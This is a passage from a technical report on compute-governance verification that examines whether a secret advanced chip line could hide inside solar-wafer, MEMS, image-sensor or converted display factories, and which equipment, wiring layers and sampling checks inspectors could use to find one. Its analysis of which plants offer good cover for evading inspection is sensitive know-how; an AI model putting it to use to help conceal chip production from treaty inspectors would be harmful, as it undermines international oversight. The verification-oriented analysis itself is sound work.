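### Companies that serve both industries

Companies that supply both solar and chip makers are harder to classify than a typical cell plant. One is TCL Zhonghuan, a Chinese company and the largest supplier of solar wafers. It shipped 53.9 GW of them in the first half of 2026, according to 中财网's *TCL中环光伏减亏加速 半导体国产替代打开成长空间* (2026). That is about five billion wafers if each yields 11 watts. In July it completed its purchase of the cell and module maker DAS Solar, according to TechNews' *中國太陽能整併加速,TCL 中環收購一道新能源* (2026).

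Its subsidiary Zhonghuan Advanced makes polished wafers for chips. It had revenue of 3.02 billion yuan in the same half-year, more than half of it from 300-millimetre wafers, according to 中财网's *TCL中环电池组件显著减亏 BC放量+半导体领先* (2026). It is building a line for another 700,000 of these wafers a month, which would bring its total to 2.1 million.

TCL Zhonghuan said in a June notice to investors that its chip business was a small part of revenue and still unprofitable, and that solar brought in nearly 80 percent of revenue in 2025, according to 每日经济新闻's *TCL中环：半导体材料业务占公司收入比重较小 仍处亏损状态* (2026). Brokers' summaries are more optimistic and present the chip business as the company's next source of growth. The company lost 9.3 billion yuan in 2025, but it still has a reason to invest in chip wafers. *China's silicon wafer makers report profit gains of varying quality* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that several Chinese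 makers of chip wafers have returned to profit, while solar-wafer makers remain deep in loss.

Wacker, at the start of the supply chain, also sells polysilicon to both the solar and chip industries. In 2025 it opened a line at Burghausen, Germany, that uses acid to clean the surface of polysilicon chunks for chip customers. Its polysilicon works would still be a poor place to hide advanced chip production, because it is a chemical plant.

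A chip-wafer plant would be better cover than a solar cell plant. It has clean rooms, polished 300-millimetre wafers and sealed boxes, all of which are normal for its declared product. It could also supply a hidden chip line with its own wafers, without unexplained purchases. A minimal line would use less than 0.1 percent of Zhonghuan Advanced's planned capacity, far too little for an inspector to notice in the plant's accounts.

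A solar company's chip-wafer plant makes blank wafers and builds no transistors, so it needs no scanner, no plasma etchers for fine patterns and no copper wiring tools. The company would struggle to explain having any of these there. But getting an inspector inside is difficult, because a company that files its accounts mainly as a solar business could leave the plant off a list of chipmakers' sites without breaking any rule.

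## MEMS and sensor foundries

MEMS and sensor plants use many of the same machines as a chip fab and print fine patterns on round, polished wafers, whereas a solar cell plant has silicon wafers and furnaces but never prints a fine pattern. Some MEMS and sensor plants also make ordinary chips in the same building. Image-sensor fabs, which make the light-sensitive chips in cameras, resemble an advanced logic line more closely than any other plant compared here.

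### How a plant makes moving parts from silicon

A MEMS accelerometer contains a tiny weight on silicon springs. When a phone moves, the weight lags slightly behind, and a circuit measures the change in the gap between the weight and a fixed electrode. The weight moves by

x = a / (2πf)²

where a is the acceleration and f is the frequency at which the weight naturally vibrates. At 5,000 hertz, the pull of gravity shifts it by about 10 nanometres. The weight itself may be tens of micrometres thick, because a heavier one gives a cleaner signal. MEMS makers therefore need deep cuts more than fine lines.

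MEMS foundries cut trenches in silicon by deep reactive-ion etching, usually with the Bosch process, which the German company Bosch dates to 1994. A plasma of sulphur hexafluoride etches the exposed silicon for a few seconds, then a second gas coats the trench with a film similar to Teflon. Ions from the plasma travel straight down, so they strip the film from the trench floor and leave it on the walls. The next burst of etching deepens the trench without widening it much. Fraunhofer IPMS's *200 mm Cleanroom Infrastructure* gives a maximum depth of 40 times the width for its research line in Dresden, which also serves customers. A slot 2 micrometres wide can therefore be 80 micrometres deep, more than a thousand times the height of a transistor's fin.

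The plant must then free the weight. In sacrificial release, it deposits a temporary layer, often glass, builds the moving part on top and etches the layer away. Liquid acid can ruin the part as it dries, because liquid in a narrow gap pulls the two sides together. For water, the pressure is up to 2γ/g, where γ is the surface tension, 0.072 newtons per metre, and g is the width of the gap. In a 2-micrometre gap, that is 72,000 pascals, about 70 percent of atmospheric pressure, and thin springs can bend until the surfaces touch and stick. Many plants etch with gases instead, using hydrogen fluoride vapour to remove glass and xenon difluoride to remove silicon.

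Finally, the plant bonds a second wafer over the first to protect the moving parts from dust and damp. Two very flat, clean silicon surfaces stick together on contact, and heat makes the joint permanent. Some products use an adhesive instead.

### Where the circuits come from

The circuit that reads a MEMS sensor is usually CMOS, the standard way of building chips, including processors, from paired transistors of opposite types. How closely a MEMS plant resembles a logic line depends largely on whether it makes these circuits itself.

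Silex, in Sweden, makes only MEMS and leaves the circuits to chip foundries. It has one 200-millimetre fab with 4,000 square metres of cleanroom and plans to add 1,500, according to its *Silex publishes prospectus and announces price for its initial public offering* (2026). In a letter to the Swedish government, Silex put its volume at about 100,000 wafers a year. Philips' *MEMS Foundry* describes a smaller plant, with more than 15,000 wafers a year and cleanrooms of ISO classes 5, 6 and 7. Philips advertises that it works with "CMOS-forbidden" materials, which chip fabs keep out because they can spoil transistors.

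Other plants build the moving parts on top of finished CMOS wafers. Qu (2016), in *CMOS MEMS Fabrication Technologies and Devices*, says this is the most widely used way to put circuits and moving parts on one chip, because the designer can choose a chip foundry and a MEMS plant separately. Texas Instruments makes the best-known example, a projector chip with an aluminium mirror above each memory cell. The plant must keep temperatures low enough to protect the circuits underneath. Qu describes silicon-germanium parts made below 475 degrees Celsius to avoid damaging the metal wiring. When researchers at Berkeley tried ordinary polysilicon, which needs more heat, they had to replace the aluminium wires with tungsten.

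A fab can also make both the circuits and the moving parts. Analog Devices did so in the early 1990s by alternating circuit and sensor steps on the same wafer. Bosch's plant at Reutlingen makes car chips, MEMS and silicon carbide power devices. X-FAB, a German foundry, added a MEMS hall beside its existing fabs at Erfurt, according to *X-FAB Expands MEMS Manufacturing Capabilities with Two New Dedicated MEMS Fabs*. At Agrate, near Milan, STMicroelectronics is converting its 200-millimetre fab to MEMS and expanding a 300-millimetre fab on the same site for power and mixed-signal chips. TSMC sells MEMS microphones and pressure sensors as well as the world's most advanced logic, but it has more than a dozen fabs and does not need to make them in the same building.

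The table gives the figures that the operators publish. X-FAB's line width comes from Fierce Electronics' *X-FAB Expands Foundry Service*, a report from 2010.

| Plant | Arrangement | Wafer (mm) | Finest lines (nm) | Cleanroom (m²) | Room air (ISO class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silex, Järfälla | MEMS only | 200 | not given | 4,000 | not given |
| Philips | MEMS only | not given | not given | 2,650 | 5–7 |
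| Fraunhofer IPMS, Dresden | MEMS on CMOS wafers | 200 | 110–130 | 1,500 | 4 |
| X-FAB, Erfurt | MEMS hall beside CMOS fab | 200 | 350 | 1,300 for MEMS | not given |
| Bosch, Reutlingen | CMOS and MEMS in one fab | 200 | 180 | 44,000 | not given |
| Bosch, Dresden | CMOS now, MEMS from 2027 | 300 | 65 | 13,000 | not given |

Fraunhofer IPMS also offers to make CMOS devices, so its line belongs partly with the Bosch plants.

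### Image-sensor fabs

The image sensor in a phone camera is usually two stacked chips. The upper chip contains the pixels, each with a light-collecting diode and a few transistors. The lower one is a logic chip that digitises and processes the signals. The manufacturer makes the two on separate 300-millimetre wafers, bonds the wafers together and thins the pixel wafer from behind so that light reaches the diodes. *The Path of CMOS Image Sensor Technologies Introduced to the Market* (Nomoto, 2025), a presentation by a Sony engineer, lists process optimisation and production capacity among the reasons for stacking.

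The lower chip is a true logic chip. TechInsights' *Sony ISP from 1.12 μm Pixel Pitch, 12 MP, Stacked Back-Illuminated CMOS* analyses one from an iPhone 15 Pro Max. It has six copper wiring layers, one aluminium layer and another copper layer for the bond. Its transistors have metal gates over a special insulating film, the same general construction as those in a 7-nanometre processor.

Sony, the largest image sensor maker, operates at a far larger scale than any MEMS foundry. It could start 100,000 wafers a month by March 2018, according to AnandTech's *Sony to Build New Fab to Boost CMOS Sensor Output*. TechRadar's *A rare glimpse inside Sony's giant Kumamoto sensor factory* describes automated carriers that bring sealed boxes of wafers to lithography, ion implantation, etching and polishing tools. Ion implanters are ordinary in a sensor factory, though they would be suspicious in a microdisplay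 plant.

A sensor fab does not have to make its own logic wafers. ChannelNews' *Sony’s Image Sensor Shipments Cross 20bn* quotes a Sony executive on tests of stacking logic made by TSMC and by JASM, TSMC's subsidiary in Kumamoto. LaPedus notes in *TSMC, Sony Form Image Sensor Joint Venture* that JASM makes chips at nodes from 28 to 12 nanometres. A fab that buys its logic wafers may still have good lithography, but it has much less reason to own tools for many layers of fine copper wiring.

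The next generation of sensors may bring those tools into sensor fabs. In August 2026, TSMC (2026) announced a joint venture with Sony to make phone sensors in Sony's new fab at Koshi, Japan, from 2029. The venture will use TSMC's "advanced process technology", but the announcement doesn't specify a node. If that means 16 nanometres or below, a factory that officially makes camera chips will contain much of what an advanced logic line needs. Japan is an unlikely violator, and inspectors would check TSMC's fabs first. But LaPedus's *Sony, TSMC Form CMOS Image Sensor JV* quotes the market researcher Yole as saying that Chinese sensor suppliers are gaining share and increasingly have access to domestic foundries. Some of those foundries presumably make logic chips too.

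### The case for sensor plants as cover

The large fabs satisfy Premise 1, the building. Bosch's Dresden fab has 13,000 square metres of cleanroom, more than twice what a minimal advanced line needs. Floor vibration is less of a problem than in a display plant. The Newport criteria put the vibration limit for Fraunhofer's 130-nanometre lines between VC-D and VC-E, the range chip fabs aim for. But most plants that make only MEMS are too small. A logic line in Silex's 4,000 square metres would displace most of the company's production.

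The host's materials (premise 2) would be harmless to a hidden chip line in only some of these plants. A fab that makes its own CMOS already has to keep harmful metals away from transistors, and the same precautions would help protect a hidden line. Lines that make only MEMS often use gold, potassium or lead compounds, which can contaminate transistors. *Design, fabrication, characterization and reliability study of CMOS-MEMS Lorentz-force magnetometers* reports that chip foundries tend to be reluctant to accept wafers that have already been through a MEMS process.

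Sensor plants provide good cover for the chemical part of premise 3, the utilities, because they buy the same acids, silane and fluorinated gases as a logic fab. Their deep etching uses a lot of sulphur hexafluoride, so traces of it in the exhaust are expected.

The tools (premise 4) also overlap. Silex has agreed to buy an old 200-millimetre chip fab in Pennsylvania and convert it to MEMS, I-Connect007 reports. The fab comes with 80 percent of the standard equipment that MEMS production needs, according to Quartr's *Silex Microsystems (SILEX) M&A announcement summary* (2026), a digest of the company's presentation to investors. That figure does not apply in reverse, because a MEMS plant may still lack what a chipmaker needs most. An old 200-millimetre fab is also far from the 7-nanometre class.

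Staff move between these industries too. Silex intends to offer jobs to the Pennsylvania fab's 130 or so employees. When SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, closed its image-sensor business in 2025, it moved hundreds of employees to AI memory, according to *SK Hynix to exit image sensor market to focus on AI chips* (Hwang, 2025). Scher and Thiergart's idea of tracking people who can make advanced chips would therefore work less well here, because a sensor company has a good reason to hire etching and lithography specialists. Those specialists would also make a hidden chip line harder to keep secret, because a lithography engineer in a MEMS plant would know what an immersion scanner was for, while a worker who assembles LCD panels might not.

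The best-equipped plants do worst on premise 5, freedom from inspection, because Bosch, TSMC and STMicroelectronics all make chips openly. Product labels could still mislead a treaty body, because a plant's best-known product may be only a small part of its output. X-FAB (2026) reported revenue of $195.6 million for the first quarter of 2026, of which $33.7 million, about 17 percent, came from microsystems. A company with that mix could truthfully call itself either a MEMS foundry or a chip foundry.

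### Wafer size, lithography and output

Most MEMS lines run 150- or 200-millimetre wafers. A 200-millimetre wafer has room for about 24 dies the size of an H100, but toolmakers build immersion and EUV scanners, along with most other equipment for advanced nodes, for 300-millimetre wafers. A 200-millimetre plant would have to replace nearly all its equipment, including the wafer-handling robots, to make advanced chips.

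This objection is getting weaker as MEMS production moves to larger wafers. Bosch plans to start making MEMS on 300-millimetre wafers at Dresden in 2027. Silex had also announced a 300-millimetre fab (Clarke, *China's Silex announces fab to make MEMS on 300mm wafers*), but in April 2026 it listed only its 200-millimetre fab as in operation.

Lithography is a much better objection. Fraunhofer's best scanner uses 248-nanometre light. A lens that works in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so even at the theoretical limit

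R = 0.25 × 248 / 1 = 62 nanometres

The finest lines on a 7-nanometre processor are about 20 nanometres wide, while Fraunhofer's limit is 110 to 130 nanometres. At 130 nanometres, lines are 6.5 times as wide, so the same circuit would cover about 42 times the area. Using repeated exposures to print finer lines would require far more accurate alignment than the normal work does, as with display machines. Bosch's Dresden fab prints lines down to 65 nanometres, which doesn't require immersion optics.

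MEMS foundries are also small. Silex's 100,000 wafers a year are equal in area to about 44,000 300-millimetre wafers, less than 0.3 percent of the 17 million that TSMC could make in 2025. A hidden line would need only 280 to 1,400 wafers a month, but each would go through lithography 80 times or more. If Fraunhofer's 1,000 wafers a month take 15 masks each (a guess), its line prints 15,000 layers a month, while 280 hidden wafers would need at least 22,400. A small MEMS plant therefore could not explain the activity of even a minimal logic line. In a fab the size of Sony's, those 280 wafers would be about 0.3 percent of the total.

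### What still separates a sensor line from advanced logic

An inspector learns from a piece of equipment only if cheating plants are more likely to have it than honest ones. In odds form, this is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue in a cheating plant / chance in an honest one)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an inspector starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a microdisplay plant hides a logic line, and an ion implanter is 100 times as likely in a cheating plant as in an honest one. Finding an implanter raises the odds to 1 to 10. Every image-sensor fab has implanters, so finding one there would leave the same starting odds at 1 to 1,000. The same reasoning applies to furnaces, polishers, etchers and sealed wafer boxes.

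Step counts don't help much either. Bosch gives about 700 steps for its car chips at Dresden, more than the 400 to 600 that AnandTech gives for far more advanced Intel processors, so the two sources must be counting differently.

Patterning capability, overlay metrology and the number of wiring layers remain informative, because the size and density of the circuits determine all three. The table gives typical values, and its alignment row uses the rule of thumb that a layer may be misaligned with the one below by about a quarter of the finest line width.

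| | MEMS line | Sensor logic wafer (28 nm node) | 7 nm logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest lines (nm) | 130 or more | about 45 | about 20 |
| Alignment error allowed (nm) | 33 or more | 11 | 5 |
| Copper wiring layers | usually none | about 6 | a dozen or more |

An immersion scanner would be hard to explain in a plant that makes only MEMS, but it would be normal in a sensor fab that makes its own 28-nanometre logic, since that node uses immersion for its finest layers. An inspector at such a fab would need to know how it uses the scanner. The mask sets could help show this, because a 7-nanometre DUV line splits its densest layers among several masks and so needs much larger sets than a sensor does. An EUV scanner would need an explanation in any sensor plant operating today.

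Overlay metrology, which measures the alignment of printed layers, is harder when several exposures share a layer, because their errors combine. If each of two exposures misses by a typical 2.5 nanometres in random directions, the distance between their lines varies by √2 × 2.5, or about 3.5 nanometres. That is most of the 5 nanometres allowed. Advanced fabs therefore measure alignment constantly, and TSMC says one aim of its 2025 lithography research is to reduce overlay errors. Fraunhofer IPMS's *200 mm MEMS cleanroom toolpark* lists an electron microscope for measuring line widths and several machines for finding defects, but no dedicated overlay tool. Sensor fabs that make logic need overlay tools, so an inspector would learn more from the tolerances set on the tools than from finding them there.

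Of these features, a large number of wiring layers is the hardest for a MEMS or sensor foundry to explain. A large processor needs many layers because it has many long connections and each layer fits a limited number of parallel wires. Fraunhofer's MEMS line deposits aluminium wiring, and its tool list includes no copper plating tool. Sony's logic die has about half as many copper layers as a typical 7-nanometre processor. An inspector can count the layers by cutting through a die and viewing the edge under an electron microscope.

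The size of the die is a quicker check but a less reliable one, because the sensor in a full-frame camera, at 36 by 24 millimetres, is slightly larger than an H100. The inspector would still have to find the right wafer. If 280 of every 100,000 wafers belonged to a hidden line, the chance that a random sample of n included at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0028)^n

An inspector who sampled 100 wafers would detect the line about 24 percent of the time, and one who sampled 1,000 would detect it about 94 percent of the time. Both figures hold only if the hidden wafers are stored with the rest, so the inspector would also need access to any closed-off area where wafers are kept.

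## Factories that have changed from one product to another

Companies regularly buy factories that made one product and refit them for another. These conversions are a better test of premise 1, that the building can house the production line, than a comparison of specifications, because the buyer has to pay for whatever the old building lacks. Most of the recent cases are in Taiwan, where chip companies need space quickly and display makers have too much of it.

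### A display plant that became a packaging plant

Innolux closed the Generation 5.5 LCD line at its Tainan plant at the end of 2023. TrendForce (2024) explains that small lines like this could no longer compete as rivals expanded their larger ones. On August 15, 2024, TSMC agreed to buy the plant for NT$17.14 billion, about $530 million. The American memory maker Micron had reportedly wanted to buy the plant too, according to Focus Taiwan.

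Reports of the plant's size differ by a factor of three. TrendForce's *TSMC Acquires Innolux's Plant in Southern Taiwan to Expand Advanced Packaging Capacity* (2024) gives more than 96,000 square metres, while TSMC's filing gives 317,445. The smaller figure is almost certainly in the wrong unit. Taiwanese buyers often measure property in ping, and one ping is about 3.306 square metres:

317,445 / 3.306 ≈ 96,000 ping

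TSMC told the stock exchange only that it would use the plant for future operations, the Taipei Times reported. Analysts correctly guessed that TSMC wanted it for CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a packaging method that mounts processor and memory dies side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring. TSMC named the plant AP8 and opened it on April 2, 2025, less than eight months after the purchase, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025).

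The ceremony probably marked the arrival of tools rather than the start of production. A week earlier, TrendForce had relayed a report that TSMC would start installing equipment in April at the earliest and might reach mass production in the second half of the year. TrendForce's *TSMC's Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024) had given the same half-year a month after the sale. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) gave a slightly more cautious forecast of small-scale production by the end of 2025, about 16 months after the contract. The forecasts hardly changed, which suggests that TSMC had no serious trouble with the building.

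TSMC's new packaging plant in Chiayi, AP7, took longer than AP8. TrendForce reports that archaeological remains found on part of the site delayed the first phase, and that tool installation in the second phase began only around the end of 2025. AP8 was ready for its tools more than half a year before that.

AP8 is now a large plant. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post from June, forecasts that it will pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. If each wafer yields about 25 packages the size of an H100's, 100,000 accelerators would take 4,000 wafers, or three days' output at that rate. Old display plants have already proved suitable for packaging on a far larger scale than a hidden logic line would need.

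### Taiwan's sales of 2026

Innolux's rival AUO sold several plants in 2026. On July 30 it agreed to sell one in Kaohsiung, called C5E, to Advanced Semiconductor Engineering (ASE), the world's largest chip-packaging company. *AUO sells two plants in two days* (Kuo, 2026) gives the price as NT$6.3 billion, about $194 million. ASE wants more capacity for advanced packaging and testing, according to CNA's *日月光擴先進封測 砸近120億取得乖乖和友達廠房* (2026). On the same day, ASE paid almost as much, NT$5.67 billion, for land and buildings in Taoyuan that belonged to Kuai Kuai, a snack maker. ASE was willing to pay for industrial land without a cleanroom, so a packaging company's purchase of a display plant is weak evidence that the plant's cleanroom was useful to the buyer.

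The largest sale followed on October 29, when TSMC agreed to pay NT$38.8 billion (about $1.2 billion) for two AUO plants in Taichung, L7 and L5C. The purchase covers nine buildings, their cleanrooms and plant systems, according to *TSMC pays NT$38.8B for AUO's Taichung display plant* (Sean, 2026). TSMC again described the intended use only as "operations and production".

Sean calculates that TSMC paid about 67 percent more per square metre than it had paid Innolux, NT$90,400 against NT$54,000. This calculation uses the 429,030 square metres on the property titles, but China Times' *台積電砸388億買台中16.6萬坪廠 友達大補185億* (2026) also gives a total usable area of 166,000 ping, or about 549,000 square metres. On that area the price is about NT$70,700 per square metre, only 31 percent above the Innolux figure. If Innolux's plant also had more usable than titled space, the true increase is between 31 and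 67 percent. TSMC bought the Innolux plant for less than either of two independent appraisals but this time paid the higher appraisal, so it evidently values such buildings more than it did.

Even so, the building shell costs far less than the tools. Six EUV scanners, at roughly $200 million each, would cost as much as the whole Taichung complex. A state that converted an old display plant to a logic line would save little of the total cost. It could save a good deal of time, though less if the plant was still operating.

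AUO is still making displays in Taichung. EconoTimes' *AUO's Handover Date for Two Plants Sold to TSMC Remains Unset* (2026) reports that on November 15 AUO had no date for handing over the plants. Workers expect production to wind down at L5C in April 2027 and end at L7 in September 2027, because AUO must first move production elsewhere and customers must certify the replacement lines. If TSMC gets each plant as soon as production stops and then needs the 16 months that AP8 took, the first output would come from L5C in August 2028 and from L7 in January 2029, 22 and 27 months after the contract. The Innolux plant was quicker partly because it had already been shut for more than seven months when TSMC bought it.

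These dates fit the general expectation that TSMC will use the plants for packaging. In August, ETTV America's *CoPoS產能狂擴張！傳台積電要買友達中科兩廠* (2026) reported market talk that TSMC would buy them for packaging, possibly CoPoS, a version of CoWoS that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had said in June that mass production of CoPoS might be two or three years away, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029. TSMC has not confirmed the plan.

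In July the server maker Quanta agreed to buy AUO's plant in Taoyuan for NT$19.7 billion and planned to start mass production there in the second half of 2027 (Kuo, 2026, *Quanta buys AUO Taoyuan factory for NT$19.7B to expand AI server capacity*). The work would mostly have been the final assembly and testing of servers (DIGITIMES, 2026, *廣達斥資197億買下友達華亞廠 伺服器新產能2H27開出*). In October AUO cancelled the sale because the two companies could not agree on the plant's specifications or delivery dates. Server assembly is far less demanding than chipmaking, so the failed sale suggests that factory buildings are not freely interchangeable even for easy uses, although the dispute may have been as much about cost as about engineering.

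AUO found another buyer at the same price in only about a month. On November 27, DIGITIMES's *友達華亞廠閃電換手新買家 197億元賣給矽品、處分利益104億元* (2026) reported that the plant would go to Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), a packaging company that ASE owns. SPIL had already bought a plant in Zhunan from the mask maker Taiwan Mask in June for NT$2.8 billion (Han, 2026, *Taiwan Mask sells Zhunan plant to Siliconware Precision Industries for NT$2.8 billion*).

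Powertech also intends to do packaging in the plant it bought from AUO for nearly NT$6.9 billion. The company expects to start mass-producing panel-level packages for the American chip designer AMD by mid-2027, according to *Powertech bets on AMD FOPLP mass production in 2027* (Han, 2026). Some or all of that work may take place in Powertech's other buildings.

The table lists the sales for which both a date and a price are public. The times to production are forecasts by the press or the buyer.

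| Plant | Buyer | Agreed | Price (NT$ billion) | Floor area (m²) | Stated use | Contract to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innolux, Tainan | TSMC | August 2024 | 17.14 | 317,445 | "operations", now packaging | about 16 months |
| AUO, Taoyuan | Quanta (cancelled) | July 2026 | 19.7 | 163,000 | AI servers | 12 to 17 months |
| AUO, Kaohsiung | ASE | July 2026 | 6.3 | not given | packaging and testing | not given |
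| AUO, Taichung | TSMC | October 2026 | 38.8 | 429,030 | "operations and production" | no handover date |
| AUO, Taoyuan | SPIL | November 2026 | 19.7 | 163,000 | not given | not given |

### One building, three products

A factory at Kunitomi, in southern Japan, has changed its product twice. Hitachi's plasma-display business made television panels there until the market for plasma screens shrank. The solar company now called Solar Frontier took over the plant and began making thin-film solar panels in 2011. These panels, like plasma screens, consist of films on large sheets of glass, so the company needed a similar hall. Solar Frontier stopped making thin-film panels in 2022.

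The Japanese chipmaker Rohm completed its purchase of the Kunitomi plant, which has about 230,000 square metres of floor space, in November 2023. It planned to start operating the plant by the end of 2024 to make SiC power devices. That schedule of a little over a year was slightly shorter than the forecast for AP8, although Rohm was preparing for a front-end process, with implanters, etchers and lithography, rather than for packaging.

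Kunitomi is better evidence than AP8 that a former glass factory can hold a transistor line. But the features on SiC devices are some 25 to 50 times as wide as the finest lines on a 7-nanometre processor, so a floor and air system that suit SiC could still be useless for advanced logic. Rohm also had less reason than a logic maker to worry about stray atoms from the plant's past, because its SiC process has far fewer and coarser steps.

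### Conversions to solar cells and data centres

Solar companies have also taken over buildings from the chip industry. In the 1990s the Japanese company Komatsu built a plant in Hillsboro, Oregon, to make silicon wafers for chips. The German solar company SolarWorld bought it in 2007 for about $40 million and opened it in October 2008 to make solar wafers and cells. The building had about 45,000 square metres of floor space, more than the 12,000 to 37,000 that a minimal logic line and its supporting levels would need.

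This conversion went in the easier direction, so it is not evidence that a building designed for solar cells could be converted the other way. It does give inspectors a reason to ask what a solar plant was before, because a factory that looks unsuitable for its present product may have foundations and services designed for chips. Komatsu's plant was for blank wafers, however, so its floor may have vibrated more than a chip fab's.

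Old display plants also attract data-centre operators. Sharp stopped making television panels at its Sakai plant, near Osaka, in August 2024. In March 2025 the telecommunications company SoftBank agreed to buy a large part of the site for about ¥100 billion. It planned to open an AI data centre there in 2026, with an initial 150 megawatts of power. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and the cooling, 150 megawatts could run roughly 107,000 H100s, about as many as a minimal hidden line might make in a year. An abandoned display plant could be more useful to a violator for running chips than for making them, because a data centre can use the plant's power supply and floor area without needing the clean air or low vibration of a chip fab.

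### Whether anyone has made advanced logic in a converted building

No company is publicly known to have turned a display, LED or solar building into a front-end line for advanced silicon logic. The known front-end conversions use processes much less advanced than the 7-nanometre class.

The nearest silicon case is a small AUO display plant in Hsinchu called L3B. Vanguard, a Taiwanese foundry, agreed in April 2021 to buy the building and its facilities for NT$905 million. The building had room to process about 40,000 200-millimetre wafers a month. Vanguard's processes on that wafer size make lines as narrow as about 0.11 micrometres. Under the Newport criteria, such lines call for a floor close to the VC-E vibration limit, which is far stricter than a display plant needs, although isolation under the tools may have made up some of the difference. The case suggests that spending enough money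 can solve the floor problem for a chip line of this kind, but Vanguard's lines are more than five times as wide as those on a 7-nanometre processor. An inspector would want to know how much of the floor Vanguard had to rebuild.

The lack of an advanced case might mean that such a conversion is impractical, or simply that no one has wanted one. Very few companies make advanced logic, and they can afford purpose-built fabs. Suppose there were 20 such fabs, about as many as Scher and Thiergart count, and each had a 10 percent chance of ending up in a converted building. The chance of seeing no conversions at all would be

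0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

If each factory had a 5 percent chance of being converted, the chance of finding no conversions would be about 36 percent. Finding none is therefore unsurprising if conversions are rare, and it does not show that they are impossible.

TSMC's choices in Taichung are more informative, because it had both kinds of building within reach. It is putting its 1.4-nanometre lines into new buildings in the same science park as the AUO plants. Construction began in October 2025, and the first building should be finished and go into production in April 2027, according to China Times' *台積電中科擴二 兩座1.4奈米廠明年投產* (2026). All four buildings should be complete by 2028. AUO's workers expect L5C to wind down in April 2027 too, so TSMC could have a new advanced fab running before it has an empty display plant to refit.

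That comparison understates the time a new building takes, because the 18 months begin only when construction starts, after TSMC has settled the land, the environmental review and the utilities. It also assumes that the company can build openly. A state hiding its chip production might accept a worse building because it already exists, and might accept low yields as well. TSMC's preference shows that converted buildings are poor value for commercial advanced logic, but not that they cannot work.

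### What the buyer gets, and what it still has to build

The new owner of a factory gets its floor space intact and, in most cases, its connection to the electricity grid. Permits can also pass with the site. According to Digital Watch's *TSMC secures key facility for AI server demand*, TSMC bought the Innolux factory to avoid the long environmental assessment that a new plant would need. An environmental review is one of the public procedures through which outsiders learn that a factory is coming, so inspectors who watched only for new reviews and new construction would have had no warning of AP8.

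The cleanrooms are worth less than their prominence in the contracts suggests. Sean points out that TSMC still has to strip the Taichung site, re-engineer its air and utilities, and install tools. The successful packaging conversions are weak evidence that such a building could meet front-end limits on air and vibration, because packaging lines print features of about a micrometre. AP8 would be just as successful if its floor vibrated too much for an immersion scanner. The Kunitomi and L3B cases are closer tests of front-end conditions, but neither building has had to keep a scanner steady enough for 20-nanometre lines, or to house an EUV machine.

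These cases also don't include a logic line that shares a site with a working host plant. Innolux had shut its line before the sale, Solar Frontier had stopped thin-film production, and AUO will move its displays elsewhere before TSMC gets the Taichung plant. The conversions are therefore evidence only about taking over an empty building.

An empty factory has no production to explain its power and water use (premise 3), so a violator would probably declare a new product for it. Chip packaging would be the obvious choice, since old display plants in Taiwan are now usually converted to it. Inspectors should therefore expect this claim and check it against deliveries of finished dies.

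### How these cases became public

Nearly every conversion here is public because the owners announced it. AUO, Innolux, TSMC and ASE are listed companies that must report large property deals, and Rohm and SoftBank had investors to inform. A state that converted a plant in secret would not announce it, so a successfully hidden conversion could not appear in this list. The cases are therefore evidence of what a building can be used for, but not of how often a conversion goes unnoticed.

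These cases do show that news can escape without the owners' help. Talk about L7 and L5C reached the press by August 10, 80 days before TSMC and AUO confirmed the sale, though the rumoured price of NT$30 billion was too low. In November, workers said when production would end, which AUO's spokesperson would not do. When a plant stops making its product, its owner has to tell customers, move staff and cancel orders for glass, and the people affected all have some reason to talk. They may talk less freely in a country that punishes leaks.

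A factory can be converted without being sold. Samsung Display is turning a former LCD line into an OLED line with no change of ownership, and it could convert a line to a more sensitive product without filing a property transaction. In August 2023 the US Semiconductor Industry Association warned its members that Huawei was buying and building chip plants in China under other companies' names. Those were chip plants, so they are not examples of a display factory used as cover. Huawei did not announce them, so an inspector who relied on stock-exchange filings would have missed them. The inspector would also miss any conversion in which the same state owns the factory before and after.

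## Metal and III-V contamination

None of the converted factories had to make chips beside a working host plant, so they did not test premise 2, that the host's materials do not ruin the wafers. The danger is cross-contamination, the transfer of harmful atoms from one product's process to another's wafers. It looks worst in plants that use III-V materials such as gallium arsenide. Still, III-V work does not rule out logic on the same site, so it is not enough reason for an inspector to cross LED, laser and GaN plants off the list. *High Voltage GaN Technology in a Silicon CMOS Environment* (Harris, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) describes a conflict between the materials of high-voltage devices and the very clean conditions in silicon fabs. Fabs have spent more than a decade learning to manage that conflict.

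### What stray atoms do to silicon

An electron in silicon needs about 1.12 electronvolts of energy to break free and carry current. Copper, gold and iron atoms create traps, energy levels where an electron can stop partway. With a trap halfway, heat can supply the energy in two steps of 0.56 electronvolts. At room temperature, one step is e^(0.56/0.0259), or roughly two billion, times as likely as the full jump. Transistors then leak current when they should be off. Makers of fast power switches have long added gold on purpose because traps also clear away leftover electrons quickly, but the leakage would ruin a processor.

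These metals also travel easily, because they squeeze between the silicon atoms. The typical distance an atom moves is

L = √(D × t)

where t is time and D is the diffusion coefficient, which rises steeply with temperature. The table gives approximate textbook values at 1,000 degrees Celsius, close to the hottest steps in a logic line. Solubility is the highest concentration that silicon can dissolve.

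| Element | Effect in silicon | D (cm² per second) | Distance in 10 seconds | Solubility (atoms per cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Traps, metallic clumps | 6 × 10^-5 | 240 micrometres | 7 × 10^17 |
| Iron | Traps | 2 × 10^-6 | 47 micrometres | 4 × 10^14 |
| Gallium | Dopant | 1 × 10^-14 | 3 nanometres | about 10^19 |
| Arsenic | Dopant | 1 × 10^-15 | 1 nanometre | over 10^20 |

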